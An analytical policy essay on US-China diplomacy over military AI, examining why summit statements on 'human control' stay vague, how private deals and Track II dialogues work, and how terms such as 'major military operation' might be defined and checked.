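Putnam thought there was a limit to how much a leader's statements abroad and at home could differ. People tolerate some difference, but "in the end either energy prices rise or they don't". He was discussing President Carter's promise, at a 1978 summit in Bonn, to stop holding down American oil prices. Anyone could look up the price of oil, but outsiders cannot look up whether an officer approved a strike. Two governments could therefore give incompatible accounts of military AI for years, because no public event forces either to change its account.

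### Summit deadlines and missing definitions

Arms control treaties are slow to negotiate. By Lipson's figures, the partial ban on nuclear tests took eight years and the Non-Proliferation Treaty more than three. A summit lasts a day or two, and Trump and Xi planned four meetings in 2026. When a deadline is close, the easiest way to finish a paragraph is to delete whatever the two sides dispute. This should produce announcements of dialogues and channels that leave the working details for later.

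The US-China AI incident channel is a good example. American officials talked about one in May, but said its form was still to be determined. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and that Beijing had not said whether it would accept. Both governments announced the channel five days after the proposal. On 17 November, almost eight weeks after the announcement, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

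The American side faced a different kind of pressure in Shenzhen. Officials had said before the trip that they would not announce agreements from the "Board of Trade", the process for mutual tariff cuts. On television afterwards, Bessent called the trade discussion "robust" but gave no specifics, so he had few results to offer besides the one on military AI.

Definitions take time to negotiate, and negotiators who disagree about what a word covers can often still agree to use it. The United States and China, for example, have published very different definitions of autonomous weapons. The US Defense Department counts any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, China described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons much more narrowly. Among other features, humans cannot stop these weapons once they have started,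 and the weapons keep learning in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself but can be shut off would meet the American definition but not the Chinese one. By agreeing on the phrase "human control", both delegations can put off that argument until someone has to apply the phrase.

Some of the delay has technical causes that diplomats cannot remove. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that tests for AI in both countries are at an early stage and mostly lack common standards, and that models change after release as developers update them and users discover new abilities. Two governments that sincerely wanted a rule such as "no system that fails test X may select targets" would first have to develop test X. Governments also have strategic reasons to fight over a definition they expect to live with for decades, so the more seriously both sides take a future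 rule, the longer they may argue before accepting it. Governments that deliberately postpone a definition should at least plan to return to it. In the AI texts, the two countries promise further dialogue but do not list definitions among its tasks.

### Beijing's fear of a trap

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". They may reason that if the United States is ahead in AI, a limit agreed now could preserve its lead. The United States has also restricted exports of advanced chips to China for years, so an offer to discuss safety can look like part of the same policy. A general principle avoids this suspicion because it applies equally to both countries and does not require China to give anything up.

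Sullivan is an American describing Chinese thinking, so his account calls for some caution, but Fudan University's commentary expresses much the same suspicion. It quotes Bessent's claim that Washington could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and his plan to put American values into the models and then "roll those out to the world". The commentary calls chip exports the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity. Beijing may well want a promise it can check, but it cares most about a promise on chips, and Stanciuc reported that the Americans kept chip controls out of the September talks on AI. Without a concession on chips, Chinese negotiators have little reason to offer one on weapons.

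Nuclear secrecy is another, older reason for general language. China has far fewer warheads than the United States, and a smaller force is safer if an enemy is unsure of its size and location. American negotiators wanted to discuss the growth of the Chinese arsenal in May 2026, but Chatham House noted that China had already ruled this out. A government that will not discuss how many warheads it has is unlikely to describe the software that warns it of an attack. China could agree to the Lima sentence about the decision to use nuclear weapons without disclosing either.

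This helps explain Xi's repeated calls for human control. A country that fears specific limits can still gain from endorsing a general principle, especially when the other country's leader keeps rejecting regulation in public.

### Washington's dislike of rules, and the Treasury's role

Trump's main objection is that rules could slow American companies. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in May that there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they see a race that only one country can win. The military buys models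 from the same companies that Trump wants to leave alone, so a precise rule on military AI could easily restrict what those companies may sell.

The US government also worries that an agreement could work against it. It now thinks that the agreements it made over China's entry to the World Trade Organization, and in the Obama administration's cybersecurity talks with Beijing, put American companies at a disadvantage. Daniel Remler, who took part in the 2024 Geneva talks for the State Department, warned that the Trump administration needed "clear-eyed expectations". A short text is the natural compromise when both governments suspect that a detailed one will favour the other.

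The Treasury leads the talks more because of who was available than because of strategy. David Sacks, the White House's senior AI adviser, left that post in March 2026, which made the trade teams the obvious channel. This arrangement affects what the Americans can promise. Before the September talks, Bessent spoke of "shared risks", according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, and the risks the Treasury knows best are attacks on banks and theft of models. In the New York speech before Shenzhen, Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". That phrase applies to all AI and doesn't specify any department that would have to change anything.

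In Putnam's account of Bonn, the negotiators trusted each other to keep promises that were clear and within their power. Bessent has no authority over the Pentagon, so by that standard he can deliver only a general text unless defence officials help to write it.

### What a public promise costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways governments can make their promises more believable. Leaders can tie their own hands by making a public commitment that their citizens will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. For military AI, a government might sink costs by refitting drones already in service so that they cannot fire without an operator's approval. Neither government has announced anything like that in connection with the talks.

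A public promise ties a leader's hands only if people at home hear it, notice when the leader breaks it, and care enough to object. Vague wording makes a breach much harder to identify. If a commander let software choose targets for a week in a small operation, the White House could say that the operation was not "major". A leader who wanted to be held to a promise would make it personally and in specific terms. After Shenzhen, the specific version came from Bessent, and Trump could easily disown it. The Chinese read-out contains no promise about armed forces, so Xi has given no Chinese audience a commitment to hold him to.

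Verdier's *The Dilemma of Informal Governance* explains why informal agreements are a problem even for an honest government. Some partners want to cooperate and others will cheat whenever they can, and nobody can tell from outside which is which. Formal agreements help because they are hard to negotiate and ratify, and breaking them has consequences. Informal agreements avoid those burdens, so a sincere partner and a cheat can issue the same statement. A government would readily publish "AI should remain under human control" whether or not it meant to comply.

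Nonbinding promises can also work. The 1978 Bonn package had no enforcement clause, but the governments carried out nearly all of it. Much of it was specific. West Germany promised extra spending or tax cuts worth 1 percent of its national product, and Carter promised to free oil prices by the end of 1980. Putnam attributes the package's success to a powerful minority inside each government that already wanted the policy and used the foreign promise to win arguments at home. The same could happen with military AI. If a statement by the two presidents mentioned approval steps, an American or Chinese officer could cite it to defend keeping one that slows down a drone unit. "Human control" is too vague to settle the argument, since the unit's commander could say that activating the drones was the human control.

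### Perhaps the leaders agreed on nothing more

All these motives apply only if the negotiators had something specific in mind and deliberately made it vague. A simpler explanation is that they spoke only briefly and the published text contains everything they agreed. Alternatively, the public text may be vague because a more detailed understanding exists in private, as with the missiles in Turkey.

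Several kinds of evidence could tell these explanations apart. An earlier draft containing specific terms that one side later cut would show deliberate vagueness. Closely matching wording in the two governments' accounts would also suggest it, since officials must have agreed on how vague to be. Orders to the armed forces, new offices or budgets would point to a fuller private agreement. If the governments agreed on nothing beyond the published words, we would expect accounts that don't match, stock phrases that the leaders had used before, and no activity afterwards.

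Lima looks deliberate, since the two accounts match and the negotiators settled for less than the allies' broader sentence.

The Shenzhen meeting looks more like a conversation that produced little. Xi's sentence about keeping AI under human control nearly repeats what he had said at the White House eight weeks earlier, so China already held that position before the meeting. Bessent had also used similar words about human judgment in New York before leaving for China. Both accounts could therefore have come from a meeting where nobody bargained over the wording. A Pentagon order citing Shenzhen, a leaked draft, or Chinese confirmation of Bessent's version would count strongly against this reading, but none has appeared in public.

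Whether the vagueness was deliberate matters to anyone who wants a checkable commitment. Negotiators who made a text vague on purpose know where they disagree and can return to those points. If they never discussed the details, someone still has to start that discussion.

### Is a vague first agreement worth having?

The argument for vague language is that it makes a first agreement possible. Chatham House credits the 2024 nuclear statement with easing fears that major powers might automate launch decisions and, "perhaps more importantly", with showing that they could agree on the subject at all. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* argued that the leaders should use the summit to build a common understanding of what AI might do and how to respond, rather than try to negotiate specific outcomes.

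General agreements sometimes lead to more precise ones. In the non-binding Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European and North American governments agreed to announce large military manoeuvres in advance. In Stockholm in 1986, they lowered the size at which an exercise required notice, doubled the notice period to 42 days and accepted inspections on their own territory. But the Helsinki text already set a threshold, 25,000 troops, that later negotiators could lower.

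A vague agreement can do harm. In 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a set of Basic Principles for relations between their countries. Lipson calls the text vague and ambiguous, and writes that it wrongly gave the impression that the United States accepted the Soviet view of competition in other regions. The political scientist Alexander George called it a "pseudoagreement". A commitment to "human control" could cause a similar misunderstanding. Washington might believe that Beijing had promised to have an operator approve every strike, when Beijing had meant only that people should be in charge of the overall operation. Washington might then treat a Chinese drone strike without that approval as a betrayal.

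Vague wording may also weaken what governments do after an agreement. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, studied whether loose wording itself changes states' behaviour. This is hard to test because negotiators tend to use such wording for the subjects they disagree on most. Linos and Pegram therefore chose an agreement that governments had almost no chance to water down. In their summary of the research, they report that firm standards can change states' behaviour even when an agreement is not binding. Weak recommendations at best do not help, and governments may even shift effort from them to the duties that the text spells out. The agreement was not about weapons, and armies may respond differently. But if the same pattern holds for military AI, officials will focus on the dialogues and channels, which the texts describe most firmly, and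 give less attention to human control.

A vague agreement seems worth having when it gives someone a specific task to finish. The Lima statement comes close because it at least identifies a decision that must stay with people, but the Shenzhen statement does not come close. If Trump and Xi return to the subject in Miami, instructing their defence ministries to define "major military action" by a set date would be more useful than adding another sentence about human control.

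## What is known of the private talks

Neither government has released a transcript or an agreed record of any US-Chinese meeting on AI. Anyone who wants to know whether the talks went further than the published statements has to rely on participants' later recollections, leaks, and experts who meet their Chinese counterparts unofficially. Some of this evidence has held up well, but some proved wrong within days.

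### How to grade an unofficial account

An account of a closed meeting is more credible if the speaker was in the room, is named and speaks soon afterwards, but less so if the speaker gains from that version of events. Confirmation by the other government, or by someone with opposite interests, matters most, because two American officials who both want to blame Beijing can agree and still be wrong.

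It is best to grade each claim separately, because a diplomat who spent a day in talks with a Chinese delegation can report what the delegation talked about but can only guess why it raised those subjects.

The press report of a coming pledge on drones and nuclear warheads, published days before Biden and Xi met in Woodside in November 2023, does badly by these standards. *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* (Patrick, Magnier and Wang) relied on two unnamed sources and did not say which government, if either, they worked for. The sources were also describing an event that had not yet happened. But Matt Murray, the US ambassador to the Asia-Pacific forum that had brought both presidents to California, said on the record before the meeting that he did not expect an agreement on AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023).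 Experts also doubted the word "ban", since neither government had shown any sign of accepting a binding limit.

The sources may have been describing what one side was asking for. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* interprets the pre-summit reports as signs that Washington wanted an agreement on nuclear command and control, or at least a formal dialogue about it. Washington got neither. Lawfare quotes the New York Times, which reported after the summit that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, would keep discussing the subject with Wang Yi, China's top foreign policy official. The leak was wrong about the result but probably right that nuclear weapons were under discussion. Nothing published since supports the leak's claim about drones.

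### Geneva

The evidence about the Geneva talks of May 2024 is better, because the Los Angeles Times spoke to four people who were there two years after the talks. According to its report, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials treated the Americans' worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to American export controls.

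All four sources attended, but they are unnamed, they spoke long afterwards, and any Americans among them had a reason to blame the other side for a failed meeting. China's own account confirms one of the two claims, that the Chinese delegation complained about export controls. RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies, quotes the Chinese read-out as expressing "a stern stance on the US restrictions and pressure" in AI. The claim that the delegation dismissed the risks has no such confirmation. Sullivan told the newspaper that the Chinese found talk of extreme risks "a bit abstract", but he is another American, and no Chinese participant seems to have given a public version.

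Others have attributed the failure to the choice of delegates. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wrote that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The delegation lists in the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) support this only in part. China's foreign ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office took part, but so did the science ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the state planning agency. Those four may have sent their own diplomats, in which case Singer could still be right. The American delegation included the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, so it is not surprising that Chinese officials raised them.

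Neither list includes a defence ministry. Even a full transcript of Geneva would probably contain little about how either army uses AI.

Ryan Hass, who handled China policy in Obama's White House, spreads the blame more evenly, faulting the American preparation too. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he called the talks "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda. His version is secondhand, since he had left government years earlier, but it fits both official accounts.

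### How the Lima sentence came about

On the day Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a reporter suggested to Sullivan that negotiators had agreed on the wording in advance and asked whether China's position had changed. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," Sullivan answered, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He left it to the Chinese to explain their reasons, and they have not done so in public.

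GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, from September 2024, noted that the White House had already disclosed China's refusal to make such a commitment. Beijing then declined to endorse the Seoul document that month. It accepted the Lima sentence in November, so either its position changed in the weeks before or the narrower wording removed its objection.

Several former American officials have described the effort. Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave the idea of discussing AI safety between leaders a "cold shoulder", but later concluded that it had little to lose by putting the topic on the agenda. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), which Daniel Remler of the Geneva delegation co-wrote, describes "a year of grinding diplomacy"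 before Lima. Sullivan, Gewirtz and Remler all worked for Biden and have an interest in presenting the result as hard won. Gewirtz's explanation is the easiest to believe because he gives American persuasion so little credit. He was unsure whether his colleagues had persuaded the Chinese or just worn them down.

It is also unclear how much the Geneva session contributed to the later agreement. *China-US launch AI dialogue*, from a newsletter on AI safety in China, says the session "produced" it, but that is hard to reconcile with the attendees' account. The agreement seems more likely to have come from the talks between Sullivan and Wang, since Biden's aides had said a year earlier that discussion of the nuclear question would continue there.

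Some descriptions of the Lima sentence go further than its text. Sullivan told reporters that it would be "stated as an agreement in our readout", but the verb in the text was "affirmed". By May 2026 the Los Angeles Times was describing an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which covers far more than the decision to use nuclear weapons. This can happen without anyone lying, because people remember the general subject of an agreement longer than its exact limits. Early accounts are therefore preferable.

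Sullivan admitted in Lima that he had no assurance the next administration would carry the agreement forward. He later said that he had urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue, but that the team was not particularly interested. CNAS writes that Trump and Xi did not discuss AI in depth when they met in South Korea in October 2025.

### Before the summits of 2026

The leaks before the two summits of 2026 were more accurate than the official statements, at least about dates and people. When a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry in early May about plans for AI talks between the governments, it had "no information available at this time", according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* A few days later, before the summit, American officials told the Los Angeles Times that quiet discussions about reviving talks on an emergency channel had already taken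 place. They said the discussions were prompted by alarm in both capitals over Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at breaking into computer systems. The ministry announced the leaders' agreement on a dialogue only after the summit, within two weeks of its answer to the reporter.

In July, five unnamed people told Reuters that the talks would take place in September, probably before Xi's visit to Washington (*US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). Four said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. One said Beijing would take another month to decide which ministries to send, and that it wanted technical rather than political discussions, which is roughly what American participants said they had wanted in Geneva.

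According to Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), two sources said on 7 September that the talks would be held in mid-September, and a White House official replied that there was "currently no planned AI-related meeting" for that period. Nine days later, Curi and Caputo reported that Bessent was ready to discuss shared risks at AI talks that weekend. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) then described the meeting in New York on 20 September. The denial may have been literally true, since the 20th is a little late for "mid-September", but it would have misled anyone who relied on it.

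Bessent's forecast was less accurate than that of the five anonymous sources, even though he was in charge of the talks and speaking on the record. In May he had said that talks could begin within four to eight weeks, a timetable China never confirmed, but they took about eighteen weeks to begin. A minister who has just returned from a summit has some reason to make the next step sound close, while anonymous sources have little reason to distort a date.

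The leaks contain less about the substance of the talks. One source said that Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks by AI, and had suggested that American and Chinese laboratories "police themselves" and share information. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, also reported the proposal for the incident alert system. None of these sources mentioned targeting, autonomous weapons or nuclear command. If Bessent's November claim about military decisions had come out of long private bargaining, we might expect some trace of it in this reporting. But a few defence officials could have kept such talks quiet, so the lack of any trace is only weak evidence against his version.

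### The missiles in Turkey

Published texts can leave out the most important part of a deal. On the evening of 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey within four to five months. President Kennedy could not say so publicly, because the missiles were there under a NATO decision and the allies would think he had traded away their defence. In public, he offered only to end the naval blockade of Cuba and to promise not to invade if the Soviet Union removed its missiles from the island.

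Two days later, Dobrynin brought a letter from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that put the bargain in writing, but Robert Kennedy handed it back. His notes for the conversation include a warning that the deal was off if Moscow published any document about it. Secretary of State Dean Rusk assured senators in January 1963 that there had been no trade, and the missiles in Turkey were gone by the end of April. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, admitted only in 1989 that he had edited Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis to hide the explicit promise. An outsider who compared the official texts in 1963 would have concluded, wrongly, that the Turkish missiles were not part of the settlement.

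Leaders also announce more than they have agreed. The day after dining with Xi in Buenos Aires in December 2018, Trump wrote on Twitter that China had agreed to "reduce and remove" its 40 percent tariff on American cars. His economic adviser, Larry Kudlow, conceded there was no specific agreement yet. Two weeks later, Beijing announced it would cut the tariff to 15 percent for three months. Trump had overstated what was settled, but China did lower the tariff. The gap between Bessent's account of Shenzhen and China's could be of the same kind. The two sides could also have reached a fuller understanding in private, as happened in 1962, though nothing public suggests they did.

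### Why a secret promise can be believed

Private promises are easier to make because nobody at home can object to them, but they are also easier to break because the public never finds out. Under the usual theory of audience costs, described earlier, they would therefore be nearly worthless.

Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) explains why governments use private diplomacy. It models a crisis in which one state can threaten another publicly or privately. Abandoning a public threat is politically damaging, which makes the threat more believable, but its publicity also makes it humiliating for the other leader to give way. A private threat can work just as well because it lets that leader concede without political damage at home. The model covers threats, and promises of restraint differ from them in important ways, but it does fit Kennedy's concession, which he could make only as long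 as it stayed secret.

Yarhi-Milo (2013) argues in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* that a leader's secret promise to an adversary is believable because the leader has accepted the risk that the adversary will reveal it. In 1962, exposure would have hurt Kennedy with Congress and NATO, and Khrushchev would have lost the withdrawal of US missiles from Turkey, so both men had a reason to keep quiet and see the deal through.

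A secret promise about military AI would be harder to enforce than Kennedy's promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. If Trump privately accepted limits on autonomous weapons and then ignored them, Beijing could embarrass him in front of Congress and Taiwan. Washington would have much less power to embarrass Xi at home, because the Chinese government controls the press there. The Jupiter promise also required a single act that took six months, and Soviet observers could see whether the missiles had left. A promise of human control would apply to tens of thousands of decisions and would have to outlast the people who agreed to it. Kennedy never told his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, about the Jupiter promise, so if the withdrawal had taken two years, Johnson would have inherited a commitment he did not know existed.

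Secrecy can also hide violations. *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, describes a "disclosure dilemma", in which a government may learn from its spies or satellites that another state is breaking a rule but cannot say so without revealing how it knows. International bodies that can protect such intelligence make it easier to share. The International Atomic Energy Agency has done this for nuclear programmes, but no such body exists for military AI. If American intelligence found that a Chinese unit had removed the approval step from its drones, Washington might complain privately or say nothing, so a lack of public accusations would not show that China was complying.

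### Track II dialogues

Experts outside government have discussed military AI in far more detail than officials appear to have. The best-known of these Track II dialogues brings together the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who then ran Brookings, led the first three rounds, which began in October 2019. The South China Morning Post reported that these rounds covered targets that AI weapons should never attack and the data such weapons use.

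The two teams had met eleven times by January 2025, when members from both sides described their work in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). They published nothing for the first few years so that people could speak freely. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue, thought the memos were among their most useful work. They showed each team that the other knew about the failures. A country that believes its rival is ignorant of the dangers has a reason to cut corners and rush out its own systems.

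Participants also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident and nobody could tell which country owned it. In some games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes a similar exercise in another series of talks. A weapon from "Green-Land" kills a pilot from "Blue-Land" because of a software error, and the players find nobody believes the explanation. One American participant said the exercise persuaded the Chinese experts to move beyond general principles. The group then drafted standards for investigating such accidents, including an assurance that a faulty system would stay out of service until its owner had fixed it.

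The work on terms produced less agreement than some descriptions imply. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief who leads the American team, said the two teams had worked together on "a glossary". Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* gives a more exact account, in which American and Chinese experts wrote separate glossaries in parallel. Dong Ting of Tsinghua said that when they discussed "meaningful human control", they looked for a common definition and also mapped why their understandings differed. Negotiators can compare the two lists to see where a shared phrase would hide a disagreement, but the glossaries do not prove that the two countries agree on what human control means.

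Participants also claim some influence over the official talks. Kahl pointed out that keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions had been an area of agreement in the dialogue before Biden and Xi endorsed it. An unnamed participant in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been on the Woodside agenda without Track II. The United States had already published its nuclear position in 2022, so the dialogues cannot have been its source, but they may have made Chinese officials more comfortable with it. The people claiming this influence have spent years on these meetings and would like to think they mattered, and no Chinese official seems to have confirmed their account.

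The experts in these talks have contact with governments but cannot commit them. The American team in Thailand met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to brief them afterwards, and it assumed that someone on the other side was reporting to Chinese intelligence. But R. David Edelman, a former White House official on the American team, told Hass that governments keep "total deniability" over what such groups conclude. Governments are not bound even when the experts agree on a text. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025), which came out of a Beijing dialogue on the digital economy that covered AI, contains recommendations that both governments are free to ignore. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, said in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that an official dialogue matters because it shows "buy-in from Beijing".

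Expert views can differ greatly from official ones. In Sisson, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a set of essays by members of both teams, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua argued that in nuclear command and in choosing targets for lethal attacks, a person must either approve each action or supervise the system and be able to step in. He added that governments should have to demonstrate this control, because in many systems the human role amounts to "formal approval or symbolic oversight". No published Chinese account of a meeting with the United States goes nearly that far, so Sun's argument is not evidence of what Beijing has promised.

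## Turning a general promise into claims that can be checked

Bessent's statement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which AsiaOne quoted, sounds more like a rule than anything else said after Shenzhen. But it does not mention AI, and taken literally, it has never been broken, because every war has begun with a person somewhere giving an order.

Before anyone can check this promise, someone has to define "major", "launched", "human" and "involved". Each word can be read narrowly or broadly, and the broad reading restricts an army more. These readings can be combined in any way, so the sentence has sixteen possible meanings.

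The Harpy, a small Israeli drone, helps to tell them apart. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there, searches for radar signals and dives on a radar whose signal matches one in its library. The original version has no link through which the crew can call it back. China bought the Harpy in the 1990s.

### Four words

American military doctrine defines a major operation as a series of battles, engagements and strikes that commanders coordinate to reach a strategic or operational goal. On that narrow reading of "major", the promise covers campaigns such as the American operations in Venezuela and Iran but excludes an individual Harpy attack. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Pentagon used AI-powered systems in those operations.

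Under the broad reading, an operation is "major" if its consequences could be. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter, fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board. No planner would have called that a major operation, but a similar mistake between American and Chinese ships could start a war. The broad reading would therefore prohibit a warship's air defences from firing at aircraft while in automatic mode. Udinmwen's article paraphrased the agreement as a ban on AI launching major "strikes" on its own, and even that small change shifts the subject from campaigns to single attacks.

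"Launched" may refer only to the order that opens an operation, which would let software pick every target after that. This narrow reading would not cover defensive weapons such as the American Phalanx and the Chinese Type 1130. These rapid-fire guns can shoot at incoming missiles without a sailor's approval, and firing them does not launch an operation. If "launched" applies to every attack, both guns would need a sailor's permission for each burst. No navy would accept that, because a supersonic missile flying low over the water may leave less than a minute between detection and impact. A broad rule therefore needs an exemption for missile defence, and the two sides would have to agree on how far it extends.

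"Human" could mean any person, including a contractor who switches the system on, or only a person with the authority to order the attack. The Trump administration already has suitable wording for the second meaning. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), its policy on AI in national security, describes the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who hold authority for a lawful objective.

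Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s, shows why authority matters. By most accounts, the country's leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and communication with the high command was lost, the power to launch passed to a few duty officers in a bunker. The officers were human, but whether they had authority to launch depends on whether leaders can give permission in advance for a situation that arises after the leaders' own deaths.

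"Involved" is the loosest of the four words. In the narrow sense, the Harpy's crew is involved because somebody chose the area and launched the drone. The broad reading requires a person to judge the particular target, with enough information and time to refuse. The original Harpy doesn't meet this requirement because nobody sees the radar it selects. A related Israeli drone, the Harop, can meet it because an operator watches through the drone's camera and can break off the attack.

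### A person at the screen

A person can take part in an attack without controlling it, most obviously because there is too little time. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India aimed a cruise missile with AI-based guidance at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025). In 30 seconds, an officer can accept a computer's classification or reject it on instinct, but has almost no time to investigate it.

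People also tend to defer to a machine's advice even when they have time to check it, which psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation and gave some of them a computer that pointed out events and recommended actions. The students knew that the gauges were always right and the computer usually right. Students with the computer noticed 59 percent of the events it failed to mention, while students without it noticed 97 percent. When the computer recommended a wrong action, the students who had it followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time, although the gauges showed the mistake.

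In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after seeing advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to defer to it, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers behave the same way, a short course on new targeting software could make an operator more likely to defer to it.

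In a similar case in combat, in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. The crew's role meets every requirement for human involvement in Bessent's sentence.

Approving targets in bulk weakens human control further. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that pace an officer could approve 180 names an hour. The Israeli army denied using the program as a list of people to attack and said analysts examined each target independently. An outsider who knew only that an officer had approved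 every strike could not tell which account was true.

Nuclear and AI specialists at a February 2025 workshop warned that people who rely on machines may lose the skill to work without them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). An army could keep its approval step for ten years while the officers who perform it become less able to spot errors.

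Human judgment sometimes works as intended. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly reported a satellite warning of American missiles as a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than the five missiles on his screen, and ground radar had not confirmed them. Petrov had a second source of information and a reason to doubt the first. A rule that only requires a person to be present does not ensure that the person will have either.

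### Definitions the two governments already have

Negotiators looking for firmer wording could start with their own governments' texts. The best known is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 policy. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that it did not radically change the older policy. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to a weapon's use. Officials deliberately chose "judgment" over "control". As Su and colleagues explain, the Pentagon regards "human in the loop" as misleading because it suggests that someone guides a weapon continuously from launch to impact, which is often impossible.

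The directive excludes cyber weapons, mines and unarmed platforms, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policies (*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*). A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense in 2023 that it does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon would not tell DefenseScoop (2023) which ones had been reviewed.

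The directive has some firmer requirements. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, listed several in a letter to Hegseth, including geographical limits on a weapon's use and a way to terminate an attack. Gallego was worried because Trump had just ordered a revision. NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No revised text seems to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can read.

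The memorandum suggests what the revision might contain. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". An army could meet that standard with a drone that chooses its own targets, if someone monitors the drone and grounds it after a mistake. The phrase "human oversight" appears once in the memorandum, in an accusation that America's competitors neglect it.

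Congress may require more. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that spells out the "appropriate levels" of judgment, Liang reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Lawmakers were still arguing over the annual defence bill on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun. The outcome matters because Hegseth told his department in January to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. If no law requires a person to approve a conventional strike, "any lawful use" could include conventional strikes that nobody has approved.

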